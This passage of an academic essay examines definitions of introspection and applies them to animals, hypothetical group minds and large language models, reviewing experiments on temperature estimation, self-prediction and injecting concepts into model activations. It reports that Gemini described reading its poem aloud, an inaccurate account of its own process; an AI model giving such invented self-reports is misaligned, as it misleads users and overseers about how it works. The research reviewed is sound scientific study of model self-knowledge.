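The measure cannot show whether an animal meets the distinctness condition. It uses only the questions, the answers and the bets, so it gives the same result whether the animal bet by using an inner monitor or by noticing its own hand waver. A keeper who watched the monkey's hand and placed the bets for it could in principle get the same score. The measure also cannot show whether an animal meets the consciousness condition, since people can score above zero on digits they say they did not see.

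Researchers might be able to test the consciousness condition in monkeys in another way. Hampton mentions that monkeys, like people with blindsight, sometimes point to where an image was although they fail to report that there was one. Nobody has established whether they can also judge how accurate their pointing is. If they could, they might be using a private signal to monitor an unconscious perception. The liberal definition would count this as introspection, but the consciousness condition would exclude it.

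### Pigs, chimpanzees and cuttlefish

Browning and Veit think animals can report on themselves in three ways. Trainers have taught some apes, parrots and dogs to use symbols, apparently including symbols for what they want. An animal can also learn to signal a feeling with a particular action. Its decision to skip or continue a task can also reflect how sure it is, as in Hampton's experiment.

Their example of a trained action is a pig that presses a lever when it is anxious. Pigs could do this whether the anxiety came from a drug, an unfamiliar object or the expectation of an electric shock. These causes have little in common outwardly, so the pigs were probably responding to something in themselves. But a pig can learn to press a lever when a light comes on without representing that it sees the light, and anxiety might trigger the press just as directly.

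Any single test is open to such doubts, so Browning and Veit recommend using several that rest on different assumptions. If the results all suggest introspection, it becomes the more likely explanation, provided the tests don't share a weakness. Declining, betting and cashing in tokens all involve a possible loss, so Carruthers can explain all three by the animal's assessment of risk. The pigs' lever is a useful addition because pressing it isn't a way of avoiding a risky question.

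Browning and Veit also suggest asking which animals would benefit from introspection, given how they live. Social and solitary animals may need to know different things about themselves, as may predators and prey. Brown capuchin monkeys would be a good test, because they rarely use the option to skip a trial in tasks where rhesus monkeys do use it. Hampton wonders whether the two species need different things from metacognition. Subias and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that capuchins don't mind taking risks.

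The liberal definition helps with this programme because it includes very simple forms of introspection. Browning and Veit hope that researchers will then spend less time on whether animals introspect and more on how they do it. But Carruthers doubts that the monkeys have even a simple form, so whether they introspect is still in dispute.

Jennifer Mather, a psychologist who studies octopuses and their relatives, is more cautious in *Can We Use the Study of Introspection to Assess Decision-Making*. She looks for cases where an animal's response does not follow automatically from what it senses, because it must then evaluate the situation before acting. An octopus bobs its head to judge distance and carries a coconut shell to use as shelter later. A cuttlefish can wait for better food, and it shows false eyespots on its skin only to predators that hunt by sight. Mather treats such behaviour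 as evidence of perceptions, beliefs and intentions. She concludes that this behaviour shows where an animal might use introspection but reveals little about the process.

Even this may be too generous, because an octopus that carries a shell for later needs an intention but does not need to represent it. Mather's examples show that cephalopods have mental states they *could* introspect, which makes them at least minimal minds in Kammerer and Frankish's sense.

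The same is true of waiting for food, but a chimpanzee experiment that Englund and Beran describe comes closer to what the liberal definition requires, because the animal appears to be managing one of its own states. Food piled up for as long as a chimpanzee left it alone. When the chimpanzee had toys, it played with them and waited longer. In another condition, it had the same toys and could see the food but not reach it, so it had no need to restrain itself. Three of the four chimpanzees played more when they could have taken the food. They may have noticed that they were about to give in and distracted themselves. A first-order explanation is also possible, since food within reach may be more unpleasant to look at when one is trying not to eat it.

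### An ape that applies a simple theory to itself

Chimpanzees can represent what another ape sees or knows, or that it wants something in front of it. Most of the evidence Kammerer and Frankish cite suggests that chimpanzees cannot represent false beliefs, though some more recent work they mention suggests otherwise. An ape that had only this simple theory of mind and applied it to itself could represent that it sees a grape or knows where the grape is, but not that it has a belief about the grape that might be wrong. Its mental states would appear to it as relations to things that are really there. Kammerer and Frankish count this as a possible form of introspection, whether or not any chimpanzee has it.

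Such an ape might do well on one of the standard tests, in which an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. Subias and colleagues report that all the great apes look into the tubes more often when they haven't seen where the food went. An ape could do this by following the rule that nobody knows what is behind a screen. It would apply the rule to itself when the screen had blocked its view, just as it would to a rival. This would count as introspecting its ignorance under the liberal definition but not under the restricted one, because the ape uses the same method on itself as on others, with evidence that any onlooker has.

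The same rule would not help an ape in Hampton's test, where the animal always sees the picture and has to judge whether it has since forgotten it. The two tests look alike if the question is only whether an animal knows what it knows, but a researcher who wants to find out how it knows has a reason to separate them. The distinctness condition separates them correctly. The consciousness condition does not help, because the ape's ignorance in the first test and the monkey's memory in Hampton's might both be conscious, or neither might be.

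### A mind with no clear edge

All these animals have bodies that make it fairly easy to say which states are theirs. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, by Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson, describes a mind whose states are hard to assign in this way. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet and exchanges signals with two hundred robots on the surface. There would be one mind if Aleph did all the thinking and the robots were only its cameras and limbs, and 201 if Aleph and the robots each thought for themselves and only sent each other messages. The "ancillary mind" falls between these cases because its parts are too closely connected to be separate minds but too loosely connected to be a single one.

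Suppose twenty robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen judge that half the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. Aleph might adopt the majority's view or average the judgements to get 54 per cent, then send the result back. The four dissenters might accept it or compromise. Aleph also tracks what each robot now represents. When it tracks a robot called A3, Aleph is introspecting if A3 is part of its mind, and the two are communicating if A3 is someone else. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* concludes that there may be no fact about which it is.

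One could object that there is always a definite number of minds. As engineers add connections, the network might suddenly reorganise itself, as water does when it freezes. Schwitzgebel and Nelson allow that this could happen, but see no reason why it always would, or why it would happen exactly when many minds become one. One could also hold that experience is all or nothing, so the number of conscious subjects must be whole. Then one tiny extra connection could turn 201 subjects into one while the robots behaved and talked as before. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue more generally in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* that the number need not be whole or definite.

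The liberal definition also presupposes a boundary, because it requires a system to represent "its own" states. But it applies to cognitive systems rather than to persons or subjects, and one system can be part of another. A3's judgement about the flowers is one of the whole network's own states, but not one of Aleph's. A researcher can therefore apply the definition by specifying which system she means, as long as she is willing to credit that system with mental states. Kammerer and Frankish's assumption that introspective information is globally accessible is a bigger problem, since a signal might reach Aleph and one platoon but not the others. Schwitzgebel, in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, points out that a designer need not make information available either everywhere or nowhere.

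Even after we choose a system, the distinctness condition needs the boundary again to separate the ways a mind learns about itself from the ways it could learn about others. Suppose engineers gradually connect a new robot to the network. At first the robot is plainly a separate mind, and Aleph learns what it perceives through a radio link. By the end the robot is as much a part of the network as any other, and Aleph still uses the link. If this is the same process throughout, Aleph could use the process by which it knows its own parts on another mind, so it never introspects in the restricted sense. If the link becomes a different process once it carries enough information, there may be no definite point at which that happens.

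The network might also be one large mind with smaller minds inside it. If each robot told Aleph in words what it saw, the network as a whole could come to represent that three-quarters of one platoon's judgements put the flowers at 70 per cent blue. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that the large mind would then be introspecting through conversations among the small ones, and the liberal definition allows this. But people also learn about strangers by asking and being told. If the large mind questioned visiting robots in the same way, its knowledge of its own disagreements would not count as introspection under the distinctness condition, just as the woman's knowledge of her anger does not count when she learns of it from her friend.

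Schwitzgebel and Nelson propose adding a dimension to Kammerer and Frankish's map, running from processes that clearly target one's own mind to processes that clearly target another's. They think some actual creatures may lie in between, including twins whose brains are joined and perhaps the octopus, which has much of its nervous system in its arms. When an octopus's central brain registers what an arm has touched, a researcher can study what information the signal carries and how it affects the animal's behaviour without first deciding whether the arm's state belongs to the same mind.

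## Language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. Models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT can describe their feelings and thought processes fluently. But their training text is full of such descriptions written by people, so a convincing self-description is weak evidence that a model has access to its own internal states.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition close to the liberal one. They count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. The model does not have to be conscious, or to know its state immediately (without observation or inference). They write "internal states" instead of "mental states" because people tend to associate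 mental states with consciousness.

Even this definition excludes some self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It wrote six lines, then described jotting down phrases, picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not read anything aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was most likely imitating what human writers say about their work.

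### A model that works out its own temperature

Their second example is sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and one word is then drawn at random. The temperature, *T*, changes the odds. If one word is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 9^(1/*T*) times as likely at temperature *T*, which is 81 times at 0.5 but only about four times at 1.5. The text therefore becomes stranger and less predictable as the temperature rises. Developers can choose a new temperature for each conversation, so a model cannot have learned the current value in training.

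When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and use that sentence to judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

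Comșa and Shanahan count both answers as introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. They do not claim that Gemini was usually right. They add that a model could go through the same reasoning in an inner monologue that users never see.

Zakharova objects that anyone who read the sentence could have drawn the same conclusion. Gemini could also have judged another model's sentence the same way. She thinks the experiment therefore fails to meet even the lightweight definition, but that definition requires only accuracy and a causal link. Her objection better supports the distinctness condition, because Gemini inferred its temperature from the sentence much as the woman in the argument infers her anger from her raised voice.

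Gemini's answer probably fails Kammerer and Frankish's liberal definition too, but for a different reason. They require the target to be a mental state, whereas the temperature comes into play only after the network has calculated its probabilities and does nothing comparable to what a belief, a desire or a perception does. Similarly, a writer who notices from her faint handwriting that her pen is running dry learns why her words look as they do without learning about her mind. Comșa and Shanahan's definition is wider than the liberal one because it replaces "mental" with "internal".

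In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare Gemini to a patient who wakes up, looks at a thermometer reading taken while she slept, and correctly says that she has a fever. They repeated the experiment with four newer models from OpenAI and Google, at 21 sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or just a sentence. The models almost always called their temperature high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting.

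Zakharova had suggested testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output, and Song and colleagues ran such a comparison. They gave each model sentences from all four models, along with the prompts that had produced them. The models did no better than chance at judging the temperature, even with their own sentences. This is good evidence that they do not know their temperature. It is weaker evidence about their access to other states, because a model can hardly show an advantage with its own output on a task that no model can do.

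### Predicting oneself and predicting others

The same comparison works for anything a model does. Felix Binder and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. They trained one model to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be, and then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggests that it had information its past behaviour did not supply. Comșa and Shanahan describe the effect as small and limited to short tasks.

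A single comparison of this kind can mislead. In the example below, the accuracies are invented, and both models have the same information about whichever model they are predicting.

| | A predicts A | B predicts A | A predicts B | B predicts B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model predicts itself best | 70% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| A is better at predicting | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| A is easier to predict | 70% | 70% | 60% | 60% |

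A researcher who measured only how well A and B predict A could not distinguish the first row from the second. To measure the advantage models have in predicting themselves, she can add the two self-prediction scores and subtract the two scores for predicting the other model. The result is 20 points in the first row and zero in the others.

But even the first row might not indicate self-knowledge. Each model might give the answer it would produce itself, regardless of which model it is predicting. It would then predict itself best, just as a person who assumes that everyone shares her taste in music will be right mainly about herself. A better comparison for A would be a near-twin, which developers trained in the same way from different random starting values. If the near-twin also predicts A 70 per cent of the time, their similarity is enough to explain A's score. If it predicts A only 60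 per cent of the time, A probably has some further source of information.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used near-twins as a control. They tested 21 open models, meaning models that anyone can download and examine, and some of these differed only in their starting values. In the first experiment the models saw pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. The researchers measured each model's own preference directly, as

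Δ = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂),

where *P*(*S*₁) and *P*(*S*₂) are the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. They also asked the model, in eight different wordings, which sentence was better or whether a sentence was acceptable.

If models could access their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own preferences better than those of a nearly identical model. The answers did not do so on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed. The correlation between answers and preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model, although every model did better than chance on both measures. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. It included nonsense and random strings of words, which had no correct answer for the models to agree on.

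This is a careful test of whether models have special access to their own probabilities, but it is a less convincing test of introspection, because "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English. A model could answer it from the grammar rules it has read, with no need to consult its own tendencies, just as a schoolteacher may mark a construction wrong even though she uses it every day.

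More recent studies have mostly found no advantage for models in predicting or explaining their own behaviour either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on facts about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model then predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), how well a model explained behaviour depended at least as much on its general ability as on whether the behaviour was its own.

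### Introspect-Bench

The main positive result comes from Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 test items that Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) present in *Me, Myself, and π*. They did not let the models write out any reasoning before making a prediction. There are four tasks:

- A model predicts which word will come at a given place, from first to tenth, in its reply to a prompt.
- It predicts which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
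- It sees one of its own replies and picks out the question that produced it from five versions with different wording.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

Scores ranged from 38 to 60 per cent on the first task and from 36 to 61 per cent on the third, where guessing would give 20 per cent. All the models scored above 90 per cent on the clues. Overall, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021).

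The rival models came from several companies and were not nearly identical, so similarity could explain much of this and is especially likely to explain the clues. Identical twins might do well at charades because they think of the same things, without either examining her own mind.

On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's quick prediction of the choice it would make after more thought was closer to that choice than its quick answer was, so it was not just reporting its first reaction. Naphade and colleagues looked for an explanation inside another model, Qwen3-32B. It spread its attention more widely over the text when asked for a prediction, which they think led to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may have predicted its choice by thinking more carefully about the dilemma rather than by consulting information about itself.

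If a model predicts its choice in a dilemma by considering the options, that would not count against introspection on a transparency theory, since people might learn what they would choose in the same way. But it would make the results harder to interpret, because a second model that thought carefully about the same dilemma might reach the same choice, and so predict the first model's choice correctly without knowing anything about that model.

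### Putting a thought into a model

Researchers can also change something inside a model and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. As a network processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference, *v*, roughly represents the concept of bread. He then added it to the activations at one layer while the model was answering a different question:

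*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Here *h* is the original list of activations and α sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. The wording was the same whether or not Lindsey had injected anything.

To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was no, to check that injections did not simply make the model say yes. It said yes no more often than it did without them. In many of its failures, the model reported no injection.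 In one, it denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean" and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations just before that word, it tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations.

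Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported between 4 and 54 per cent of injections, and Llama 3.1 405B between 4 and 32 per cent. Neither model falsely reported an injection in a few dozen control trials. But even at the best layers, Qwen named the right concept only 14 per cent of the time, and Llama 13 per cent. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three-quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

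The injection normally continued while the model wrote its answer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped it before the answer began, Qwen detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When a model does name the concept, this is probably because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a similar result in a smaller model that handles both images and text. The model reported 61 per cent of concept injections but named only 3.3 per cent of the concepts.

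*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the process inside another open model, Gemma3-27B. By default, certain features in its later layers make it answer "no". An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress the "no" features. Naming the concept relies on largely different parts of the network. The circuit is missing before post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before then, the model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. Weakening the finished model's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 11 to 64 per cent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7 per cent. Models may therefore register many injections that they don't report.

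### What does the model notice?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass Lindsey's test just by noticing that something about the trial is irregular. They added trials in which they injected nothing and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injected thought on these trials. The models still could not distinguish these trials from those with a real injection when they could answer that someone had manipulated the text.

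Singh and colleagues think introspection in a strong sense has two requirements. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on information the input does not supply. Lindsey's test meets this requirement by design. The second is that the system represents something *about* one of its own representations, and they think no current evidence establishes this. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could give the same reports as a real monitor.

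The trials with the obsessive prompt are less damaging than they look. A woman may notice that she feels faint without knowing whether the heat or her medicine is the cause. Similarly, a model told that it is obsessed with bread may well be in an unusual internal state, so it may be right about the state and wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a monitor could represent a state without representing where it came from. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) goes further and argues that detecting an unusual internal change counts as introspective access if the report depends on the change, is based on information obtained internally, and is not just a direct translation of the change into an answer.

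The printed rule is a more serious objection, similar to Carruthers's objection to the monkey experiments. Large activations might make a model output "yes" without the model representing anything about them. As with the monkeys, the liberal definition does not settle whether there is a representation, because it leaves "representation" undefined.

Some results from Lederman and Mahowald's own controls are also worrying. They asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection. For injections at many layers, Qwen answered yes about the other model as often as about itself. At one of the layers where it did distinguish the two, it claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent of its coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer it reported injections in itself more often than any of these things, so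 part of the effect does seem specific to its own state, but the rest looks like a general tendency to answer yes to odd questions.

### Applying the two conditions

If introspection must be of conscious states, it remains open whether these models introspect. To say that Claude introspected the injected concept of bread, one would have to show that the concept was conscious in Claude at that moment. If "conscious" means phenomenally conscious, people could agree about every result in this section and still disagree about whether the concept was conscious. Claude's detection of the concept would not settle this, because how far introspection is evidence of consciousness depends on the theory of consciousness one accepts.

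The distinctness condition is easier to use, at least if it requires distinct access rather than distinct machinery. Researchers can give an outsider the same text and see whether the model still does better. But they use "privileged access" in two senses. For Singh and colleagues, it concerns where the information comes from. In the temperature study, Song and colleagues require introspection to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation.

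Detecting an injection meets the requirement about sources, because a reader who sees only the prompt has no evidence of the injection. Whether it meets the requirement about reliability depends on what the third party is allowed to examine. An engineer who could read the activations might catch most strong injections by quickly checking the size of the activations, far more than the 20 per cent Claude catches. It would be odd if a model stopped introspecting because its engineers had found a better way to detect injections, so the source of the information is a better test of introspection than reliability.

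The condition is much harder to apply if a distinct process must have its own mechanism. A language model is a single network that learned to describe itself, other models and people from the same text, and the same layers produce all these descriptions. The circuit in Gemma is the best candidate so far for a separate mechanism, but researchers would have to show that its features don't also help the model detect other oddities, such as an out-of-place remark by a character in a story. The circuit's origin gives some reason to doubt that it is separate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that developers can produce the ability by training a model to prefer some answers over others, and that the training doesn't need to cover any particular subject.

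The table classifies each result under the liberal definition, the liberal definition with only the distinctness condition added, and the restricted definition. "Distinct" here refers to the source of the information.

| Result | Liberal definition | Liberal definition plus distinctness | Restricted definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini describes how it wrote a poem | No | No | No |
| Gemini works out its temperature | No, unless temperature is a mental state | No | No |
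| Models judge grammar | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Models predict their own choices in dilemmas | Arguably | Not established | Not established |
| Claude detects and names an injected concept | Probably | Probably | Only if the concept was conscious |

The restricted definition can rule out the temperature report without settling whether Gemini is conscious, because the report relied on text that anyone could read and so fails the distinctness condition. Only the last row depends on whether the model is conscious, and that row has the best evidence of introspection. The "probably" in that row rests on the assumptions that an injected concept is enough like a passing thought to count as a mental state, and that the model represents it rather than merely reacting to it. The success rates may also be out of date, because developers have since released stronger models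 than Opus 4 and 4.1, which were the most capable models Lindsey tested and the best at his task.

If "conscious" means access-conscious, the restricted definition clearly excludes some cases in which a model detects an injected concept. When Claude detects an injection and names bread, the concept of bread is evidently available for report. But suppose that Qwen receives an injection of "volcanoes", correctly reports an injected thought and says that it is about apples. The concept of volcanoes was apparently not available for report, so the injected state was not access-conscious, although Qwen detected it by a route that no outside reader could use. It is hard to find cases in humans where a distinct process detects an unconscious state. The liberal definition can include such cases, since a system need not represent its state accurately to introspect it, but the restricted definition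 cannot. A company that wanted its models to warn it of tampering would have good reason to study these cases together with those in which the model also names the right concept.
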